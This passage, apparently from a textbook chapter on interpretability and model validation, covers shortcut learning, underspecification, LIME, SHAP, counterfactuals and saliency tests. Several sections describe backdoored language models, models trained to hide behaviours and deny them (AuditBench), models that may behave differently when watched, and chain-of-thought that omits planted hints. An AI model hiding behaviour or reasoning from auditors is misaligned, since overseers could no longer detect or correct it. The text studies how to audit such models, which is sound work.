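where 1 would be a perfect match. If the lender had started with B as its reference, B would score 1 and A would score 0.24. The measure detects a change, and a person still has to decide which version is right. It also needs a limit. In the Telegram experiment the distance from the reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which is below the 0.20 at which Shakhovska and colleagues withhold approval elsewhere in the paper. A person reading the profile would have had a better chance, since the planted cue accounted for half of the 20 largest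 increases.

Anyone who reads model B's formula will ask why using a broker counts for so much. A large network's weights are just as exact as B's, but there are far too many to read. That difference in size matters a great deal here, even if it is the only way machine-learned models differ from traditional scientific ones, as Gambhir and colleagues hold. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, and the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time. They acknowledge that their own inspection missed it because they had measured the model's responses on ordinary messages that didn't contain the phrase.

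### Questions that more data cannot settle

Statisticians say that data fail to *identify* an answer when two answers would produce the same data. The bank that approved 700 of 1,000 applicants has this problem, because its records would look the same whether 7 percent or 37 percent of all applicants would have defaulted.

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove that no method can overcome this with more data of the same kind. If a method could find the right answer in both situations given enough records, its estimate would almost always be below 17 percent when the true rate was 7 percent, and above 27 percent when the true rate was 37 percent. But the records follow the same pattern in both situations, so the estimates must too. The estimate would therefore have to be both below 17 percent and above 27 percent nearly all the time, which is impossible.

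More computing power doesn't help either. Sosa and Betancourt list the remaining options: collect data differently, bring in outside evidence, make a stronger assumption, ask a different question, or report the whole range of possible answers. If the bank can't afford to make trial loans to applicants it would normally refuse, it can report the range, 7 to 37 percent.

Reading the model would not help the bank, because the missing repayments aren't in any formula. Inspection helps with A and B because the unknown in those cases is a fact about the model. But the weight of 8 shows only that B penalises brokers' customers, and the lender would need repayment records to find out whether the penalty is justified. Sosa and Betancourt accordingly don't require every predictive model to be interpretable. They think the need for interpretability depends on the question, how the model will be used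 and how serious mistakes would be.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Even without sabotage, a model can learn to rely on a cue that happens to predict the answer in the available data but isn't the intended evidence for it. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks using similar data. The 408 images with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources could therefore help a network predict the diagnosis. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on images from Spain.

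To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the networks were using the markers.

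The ordinary external test had already revealed much of the problem, but some shortcuts also worked on the Spanish images. Patients' positions differed between the images with and without COVID-19 in both collections, so even the Spanish results probably overstated how well the networks recognised disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation alone may not be enough and that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence supports a slightly different conclusion, because the maps suggested what to look for but the researchers had to change the images and observe the outputs to prove it.

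Later work supports the concern. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcut learning was a major reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. Better data collection can therefore remove some shortcuts before training.

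*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) extended the marker swap to whole diseases. Its program edits a real X-ray to add one finding, such as fluid in the lungs, and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Radiologists judged 93 percent of 800 edited images realistic. In every existing model tested, adding one disease also changed the predictions for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia.

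Some of those changes may have been correct, because the editing program often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. Training on edited images still raised the AUROC for hernia, compared with training only on the real images, from 0.82 to 0.92 on the American collection and from 0.78 to 0.90 on a Spanish one. But it also made the model tend to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each edited image added only one disease.

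### Equally accurate models that disagree

The X-ray networks learned shortcuts because the shortcuts worked on their training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different cause of failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Which of these models it produces is more or less arbitrary, and they may perform very differently on other data.

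In one experiment, researchers trained 100 language models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models had the same design and training data, and differed only in random choices made during training. All were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate. The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which the grammar settled the answer but a stereotype about someone's occupation could interfere, and measured how closely each model's tendency to link women with an occupation followed the actual share of women in it. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy was almost no help in predicting its correlation.

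Nobody built these models to differ, so they are better evidence than the constructed pair was that equal test scores can hide real differences. They also show that a buyer may be able to get a better model without losing accuracy. But a test of outputs again revealed the difference, because the researchers had thought about which sentences to try.

Chance can also produce apparent differences. The accuracy of ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions seemed to vary more on some skin types than overall. When D'Amour and colleagues checked how much of this could be sampling noise, only one of the four skin types still stood out, and they treat that result as exploratory.

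These language models are small by today's standards, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the general problem remains. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) introduced a method that trains several models to be equally accurate on familiar data but to behave differently on other data. The more such models the method can find, the less the familiar data determine how a model will behave elsewhere. The paper concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and that a model may do well on unfamiliar data by accident.

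### Can inspection certify a large network?

The case for inspection is strongest for a model that can detect when someone is testing it. The hidden input v could then be a sign that no test is under way, which a tester would find very hard to switch on. Some AI researchers fear that advanced language models could behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards. They hope to expose this through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a network.

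In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues for examining models' internal workings. He says that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He wants a test like an MRI scan that is likely to reveal deception, power-seeking and other faults whatever the model says. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Its researchers had already found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3 percent.

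Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, criticised this view, which he once held, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that a model's behaviour can mislead but thinks inspecting its internals has equally deep problems. Above all, inspection can't easily show that a model has no mechanism for deception, because researchers who find none may have missed one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99 percent of a network would be enough. Nanda doubts that either approach can provide highly reliable safeguards for AI far more capable than people, but he would use both because they may fail in different ways.

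By December 2025, interpretability researchers had divided over how much of a network to try to understand. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in favour of work it could test on practical tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the goal of full understanding, citing progress in finding simpler, more faithful descriptions of small parts of networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks should be easier to study than living things because they are closed, deterministic and built by people. That is a good reason to keep trying, but people designed only the training procedure, not the mechanisms it produced.

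Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the two approaches in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of cases. The three best tools raised that to between 52 and 58 percent. They used a second AI system to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the model's workings.

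Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the group of models where they did best, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. Sparse autoencoders, the method behind Anthropic's 30 million features, made little difference on any group. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often failed to use the evidence it had, so a more skilled one might have used these tools better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that results for implanted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. Even so, the best tool missed about two hidden behaviours in five, far too many for a certificate of either kind.

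A mathematical proof could partly address Nanda's worry about missing something. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops methods for identifying the part of a network that drives a behaviour, with a guarantee that holds across a continuous range of inputs. But someone has to specify that range, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside it.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues reviewed the field in November 2026 and found it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Amodei is right that good behaviour in tests can't rule out such failures, but nobody can yet rule them out by inspection either. For now, inspecting a large network is useful for finding problems, but a clean result is weak evidence that there are none.

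### Checks with and without access to the model

The checks an evaluator can run depend on whether they have only a file of past predictions, can submit new cases, or can examine and retrain the model.

| Check | Access needed | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate results for each group and site | Past predictions and outcomes | Failures that an average hides | Shortcuts that work at every site |
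| Change one detail of a case | Ability to submit cases | Reliance on that detail | Details nobody thought to change |
| Hide the part that should matter | Ability to submit cases | Predictions that don't depend on it | A wrong cue within that part |
| Retrain with different random choices | Training program and data | Cases the data leave unsettled | Mistakes that every copy shares |
| Read or alter the internal workings | The model's weights | Unexpected weights or hidden behaviour | Whatever the reader can't find or understand |

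A buyer who can submit cases should begin with the inputs that hardly vary in the test data. Setting each of them to other plausible values would have exposed the broker weight in minutes. If a slower but trusted method exists, the buyer can also use it to check the model's answers on extreme cases. Because such checks are possible, Gambhir and colleagues accept an opaque model as a fast substitute for a physics simulation, as long as someone has compared the two across different conditions.

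Hiding part of an image detects shortcuts better in some tasks than in others. *Mask of Truth* used this method and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, but no sign of them in models that detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye. A glaucoma model may still rely on the wrong feature within the right part of the eye.

Retraining is worthwhile if the developer can afford it. Two yes-or-no models that are each 90 percent accurate can disagree on up to 20 percent of the test cases, and on an even larger share of cases outside the test set. The cases where they disagree are good ones to send to a person.

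An evaluator with access to a network's weights needs to distinguish the information the network encodes from the information it uses to make predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 networks for tissue images, several of which grouped the images more by hospital than by biology. This grouping alone doesn't prove that a diagnosis depends on the hospital. To find out, the evaluator has to change the visual features that identify the hospital, keep the tissue the same, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

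For language models, further training can also bring out hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested. The seven were chosen from 13 because they clearly showed their behaviour when given suitable prompts, so subtler cases might be harder. Where a company won't release its weights, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits on its premises, evaluation by a third party, or leaving a copy of the weights with a trusted holder. A hospital or court could require one of these in its contract, along with the right to submit its own test cases.

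## Explaining an opaque model after the fact

A buyer who can submit test cases to an opaque model can use a separate program to submit thousands of them and summarise the pattern in the answers. Many post hoc explanations are produced this way. Others also use the model's internal calculations, but in both cases the opaque model still makes every prediction.

### A simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the opaque model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain how a model classified an email, LIME goes through four steps:

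1. Make thousands of copies of the email, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its answers.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few words, perhaps ten, that comes as near as possible to those answers.

The user sees the ten words and their weights. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

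Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If the model behaves irregularly even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe it well. The explanation may also use the wrong kind of pieces, since a model that classes photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint isn't responding to any particular patch. They tested LIME on models that used at most ten words per case, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90 percent of them. Nobody can run this test on a truly opaque model, because the words that matter to it are unknown.

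### Sharing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a lender's model predicts a default risk of 0.2 for the average applicant. For one woman, knowing only about her missed payments raises the prediction to 0.5, knowing only about her debts raises it to 0.3, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. How much each fact adds depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages each fact's contribution over the possible orders.

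| Order | Missed payments add | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debts first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

These averages are called Shapley values. Adding them to the starting point gives the exact prediction (0.2 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.9). Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way of dividing up the prediction that meets three conditions. The contributions and the starting point must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before in every combination.

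The theorem determines the SHAP values, but readers may still misinterpret them. Without the missed payments, the woman's risk would fall by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, but she might think from the SHAP value that it would fall by 0.45. The difference arises because 0.3 of the total increase of 0.7 appears only when both facts are present, and SHAP gives half of that 0.3 to each.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so a program calculating Shapley values fills the gap with other people's data. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, which can produce an applicant aged 19 with 30 years of employment. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the Shapley values from a sample of them. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that the results also depend on how an analyst represents an input such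 as age or race.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives cases where SHAP assigns zero to the input that determines the prediction. In an invented example, a model predicts one night in hospital for planned operations, whatever the patient's age. For emergencies, it predicts no nights for young patients and four for old ones. If all four kinds of patient are equally common, the average prediction is 1.5 nights. For a young patient with a planned operation, SHAP gives the planned operation a contribution of zero and the patient's youth a contribution of −0.5, even though the model ignores age for planned operations. The arithmetic correctly describes how this patient's prediction differs from the average, but it would mislead a patient who wanted to know what determined the prediction.

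### Heatmaps and changed facts

There are several ways to make saliency maps like those DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays. The simplest is to calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which is common in medicine, does something similar with the larger patches in one of the network's last layers. Occlusion hides or blurs one patch at a time and records how far the score drops. Rudin objects that a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the network used them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical.

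A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a change, a program looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (score of x′ − target score)² + distance between x and x′,

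where x is the real case. It increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input usually varies, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance affects the answer. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

income in thousands of pounds − 3 × missed payments

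is at least 30. An applicant with £30,000 and five missed payments scores 15. An income of £45,000 would be enough, and so would a record with no missed payments. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and missed payments by two, the distances are 1.5 and 2.5, so the program reports the income. If incomes typically vary by only £5,000, it reports the missed payments. Both statements are true, but the applicant can't undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

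A lender with several counterfactual explanations to choose from can pick the most convenient one. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), it is often easy to find one that leaves out a sensitive attribute. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades, and for both black students in their examples, the change needed for an average score included being white, which shows that the network used race. A counterfactual that left out race would not have shown that the network ignored it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

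### Does an explanation have to be perfect?

Rudin argues against all methods of explaining an opaque model after the fact. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be a readable model and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, so people can't trust it, and she concludes that they can't trust the model either.

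Rudin's argument works only against an explanation offered as a full substitute for the model. A counterfactual has a narrower purpose, so it can leave out nearly everything about the model and still be exactly right, as anyone can confirm by resubmitting the application with the higher income. A lender that has both the model and the simpler imitation can also find some of the wrong 10 percent by running both on the same applicants and comparing the results. If they disagree mainly about self-employed people, the lender can use the imitation for everyone else. The last step of Rudin's argument doesn't follow either, because a hospital may have good evidence from validation that a model works even if every explanation of it is poor.

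Rudin's better objection is that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Suppose a model flags everyone with more than three previous arrests, which covers 80 percent of one racial group and 20 percent of another of the same size. An imitation that flagged everyone in the first group and nobody in the second would match the model's prediction for 80 percent of people. A defendant would then be told that the court's model flagged him because of his race, even though the model has no information about race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores.

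Agreement on ordinary cases therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. In this example, a list of the model's inputs would expose the error. If the model does receive the suspect input, someone can change only that input and see whether the prediction changes. Rudin also wants people to call these imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which describes many of them fairly.

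### Tests of faithfulness

In a well-known early test, reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and drew the maps again. Maps made by simple gradients and by Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but those made by guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A map can therefore pick out a bird because the bird has a clear outline, regardless of what the network has learned about birds.

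Later work weakened the conclusions that can be drawn from either passing or failing the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for its intended purpose.

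Another way to test an explanation is to remove the parts of the input it marks as important and see how far the prediction falls. But an X-ray with a black square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because of the square and not because of what it covers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes how this problem led researchers to replace the removed parts with more realistic content.

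It also matters whether researchers remove the marked parts or keep only those. Suppose a model predicts a 90 percent chance of pneumonia when a patient has fever and a cough. For any other patient, it predicts 50 percent if the lungs crackle and 10 percent if they don't. One patient has all three signs, and two explanations each name one of them.

| Sign named | Prediction from that sign alone | Prediction without that sign |
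|---|---|---|
| Crackling lungs | 50% | 90% |
| Fever | 10% | 50% |

*Sufficiency* favours the crackling, because that sign alone comes closest to giving the full prediction. *Comprehensiveness* favours the fever, because removing it lowers the prediction most. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these measures and a third can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that whoever picks a measure must justify it by the explanation's purpose. A doctor who suspects a faulty thermometer needs to know what the model would predict without the fever, so comprehensiveness is the right measure for her. A seller who tells a buyer only that an explanation is faithful hasn't given enough information.

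### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, so inputs that ranked high with one method tended to rank low with the other. The methods disagreed more on text. In 86 percent of answers to a follow-up survey, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

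Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they often measure different things. In the loan example, missed payments add 0.3 to the average prediction, account for 0.6 of the final one, and have a Shapley value of 0.45. All three figures are correct, but a report can mislead readers if it calls one of them "importance" without explaining what it measures. An analyst should decide what they need to know before choosing a method, rather than collect several lists and look for inputs that appear in all of them.

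Changing the model can alter the explanation too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that the explanations differed. Each explanation may be accurate for its own model, but this disagreement makes a SHAP list, like the Broward rule lists, weak evidence about what causes the outcome.

### Explanations that hide a bias

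A model's owner may want a flattering explanation of it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can decide purely by race while its LIME and SHAP explanations give no sign of it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), such concealment remains possible even when outsiders can see the model's predictions, as long as auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model itself.

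Detection has improved somewhat. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the 2019 attack and tested a new measure of explanation quality, which always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. But this was only one known attack, and a company with something to hide could try others. A regulator looking for discrimination does better to compare decisions and errors across groups than to rely on explanations. Wachter and colleagues, who favour explanations for other purposes, also expect large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

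### Can a heatmap warn of a mistake?

Makers of medical software often show a heatmap beside each prediction in the hope that doctors will notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the maps can be used this way. They trained two networks of different designs at one American hospital, then applied them to X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so a way to identify the errors would have been useful.

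On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5 percent of the time for one network and 38.1 percent for the other. Other radiologists, marking the same findings by hand, reached 88.8 percent. A miss is hard to interpret because the map may misrepresent what the network relied on, or the network may have relied on the wrong part of the image.

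The researchers then measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this or the network's confidence was the better sign of error. The figures below are for the network whose Grad-CAM maps did better at Stanford.

| Flags kept | False alarms, training hospital | False alarms, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| The half with the most concentrated maps | 64.8% | 50.3% |
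| The half with the highest confidence | not given here | 42.1% |

Choosing which predictions to keep by map helped in Hanoi, but less than choosing by confidence. At the training hospital, choosing by map was slightly worse than keeping every prediction. Adding the map measure to a warning based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi it made the warning worse for this network, because the maps there were more concentrated for right answers, whereas at the training hospital they had been slightly more concentrated for wrong ones. The result is less surprising for some common networks, because their maps only rearrange the score and so can't provide independent evidence about it.

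Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist looking at the map might notice something the measure misses. Still, these maps had passed the randomisation test, so the study shows that a method can depend on what the network learned without helping with the task people most want it for. A hospital that wants a warning about doubtful predictions should start with the model's confidence and check it on local patients.

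### The medical objections and the developers' reply

Two 2021 articles argued against requiring explanations for medical AI. In one of them, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam described how explanation methods can fail for individual patients and recommended thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations.

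In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues say these methods give doctors "ersatz understanding". A doctor feels she understands the model, but the reasons she sees may not be the ones that produced the prediction. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that after an accident a post hoc account may obscure the cause. Requiring every medical model to be explainable could also keep out accurate models that are hard to imitate. They recommend that regulators ask for clinical trials, much as London would, and let users try a model with varied inputs to see how its predictions change.

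Babic and colleagues' argument is strongest against treating an explanation as proof that a particular diagnosis is right, and the results from Stanford and Hanoi support it. They would still want an interpretable model from the start for some decisions, such as using predicted kidney damage to decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine. They would accept a somewhat less accurate model there because the hospital owes patients a fair and open procedure.

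They also concede that explanations can help researchers improve a system, and the methods have their best record in this use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94 percent accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On web pages collected separately, the classifier was only 57.3 percent accurate. When it was retrained without many of these words, its accuracy fell to 88.6 percent on the original test but rose to 69 percent on the web pages.

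People without training in machine learning could also use the explanations. Online workers who saw them usually picked the better of the two classifiers. Others deleted words that seemed irrelevant, in three rounds that took about 11 minutes in all. The retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations and 3 afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The fault was easy to recognise because everyone knows that snow in the background doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf. A doctor looking at a list of 30 laboratory values may not be sure which ones are irrelevant.

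An unreliable explanation does less harm when a developer uses it than when a doctor does. If LIME points to the wrong word, the developer deletes it, retrains the model, sees no improvement and has lost an afternoon. A doctor who accepts a wrong explanation may base a patient's treatment on it, and she can't rerun the case to discover the mistake.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) shows how a developer can use saliency maps carefully. Dense breast tissue appears white on a mammogram and can hide a cancer. On 1,345 images with cancer, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer in 44 percent of dense breasts and 58 percent of others. About half of that gap came from differences in the cases, mainly because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as specks of calcium, which the maps locate poorly. To test whether the networks also contributed to the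 gap, Jaheen replaced each cancer with an imitation of the surrounding tissue and measured how far the score dropped. It dropped less in dense breasts, so the networks were relying less on the cancer there. Comparing AUROC alone, 0.755 in dense breasts against 0.820 in others, would have shown that the networks performed worse in dense breasts, but not that they relied less on the cancer. The images were scans of old film from a single collection, so the result needs repeating on modern equipment.

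## Reasons written by language models

Heatmaps and SHAP values leave much for the reader to interpret. A large language model can write reasons in sentences, for its own answer or for another model's, and a doctor can read them like a colleague's note. Suppose a language model reads a patient's record and writes, "Probably pneumonia, because of the fever and the crackling in the left lung." This could be an accurate report of how the model reached its answer, or a plausible story, produced because people usually give such reasons for that diagnosis. The doctor could also treat it as a justification and check it by taking the patient's temperature and listening to the lung. The sentence can be a good justification even if it is a false report, for instance if the model relied on a referral letter that named the disease.

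### Where the sentences come from

The most restrictive method, *rationale extraction*, limits a model's explanation to passages from its input, with no added commentary. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a report on a bowel scan and a diagnosis of Crohn's disease. Developers train two networks together. One selects passages from the report, and the other predicts the diagnosis from those passages. If the second network sees nothing else, the passages are certainly enough for the prediction. But the first network has read the whole report, and nobody can follow how it chose the passages. It could even encode the answer in its selection, for example by including a stray comma whenever the diagnosis is positive.

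Most language models write their reasons as free text, either before or after the answer. They produce text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything already written. Reasoning written before the answer, called *chain of thought*, can therefore influence it. An explanation requested afterwards can't have influenced the answer, though it may still correctly describe what caused it.

A language model can also put another model's attributions into prose. In the earlier loan example, SHAP gave missed payments a higher value than debts. A language model might write, "Her missed payments raised the estimate most, because she struggles to manage money." The first half comes from SHAP, but the language model added the reason. It might also misread the SHAP value as the amount by which a clean payment record would lower her risk. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, describes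 users' ability to point to an unclear passage and ask for a better one as an advantage. The new version may be easier to read, but the request doesn't give the language model any more information about what the lender's model computed.

Even quotations need checking. *SAE-Audit* (2026) asked two language models to make predictions from 250 clinical trial protocols, such as whether the trial would be completed, and to support each prediction with up to five word-for-word quotations. Between 16 and 19 percent of the quotations could not be found in the protocol. Some may have been loose paraphrases, which are less serious than inventions. But if 18 percent of quotations fail and the failures are independent, a rationale with five quotations has a 0.82⁵, or about 37 percent, chance of containing no failures. A program can search for each quotation in a fraction of a second, so there is little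 reason to show users the ones that fail.

A language model can quote a passage accurately even if that passage did not influence the prediction. *SAE-Audit* therefore measured the comprehensiveness of the cited passages, meaning how much the prediction changed when they were deleted. It compared this with the change for random passages of equal number and length, because deleting almost any text can change a prediction a little. For trial completion, the language models' rationales were less faithful than the explanations from the study's own method, which predicts with a weighted sum of recognisable concepts and presents its largest terms as the reasons.

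### Planting a hint

Deleting text shows whether the cited evidence mattered. It can't reveal an influence that the rationale leaves out, so researchers plant one whose effect they can measure:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
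4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25 percent. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported rates of 25 percent for their company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

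Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, now scored 74.8 percent. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his standard for acknowledging them was broader, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model in between. The rate therefore depends partly on the test, so models can't be reliably compared across studies that ran it differently.

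Young's results depend heavily on the marking method. His main judge was one language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
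| "A Stanford professor believes this answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Someone obtained this answer without authorisation" | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Reasoning that mentions the professor but gives other grounds for the answer passes the word search and may fail the judge's test, though the mention would still alert a careful reader. Both procedures also count some answers that changed by chance rather than because of the hint, since rewording a question can flip a model's answer. There is no reason to expect a mention of the hint in those cases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

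Which part of the output the user reads matters more than any of this. Many models write a long reasoning trace and then a short reply, and some products show only the reply. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the traces and 28.6 percent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the hint in their replies, but short replies leave out most things, and the count can't show whether the hint was suppressed or just left out for brevity. Either way, a hospital that sees only the replies is missing most of the evidence, and it should ask for the traces before it signs a contract.

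### Is an omission the same as a false account?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint experiment counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network spreads its calculation over many parts, so an explanation a few sentences long has to leave most of it out, just as someone explaining why they chose a restaurant doesn't mention everything that influenced them.

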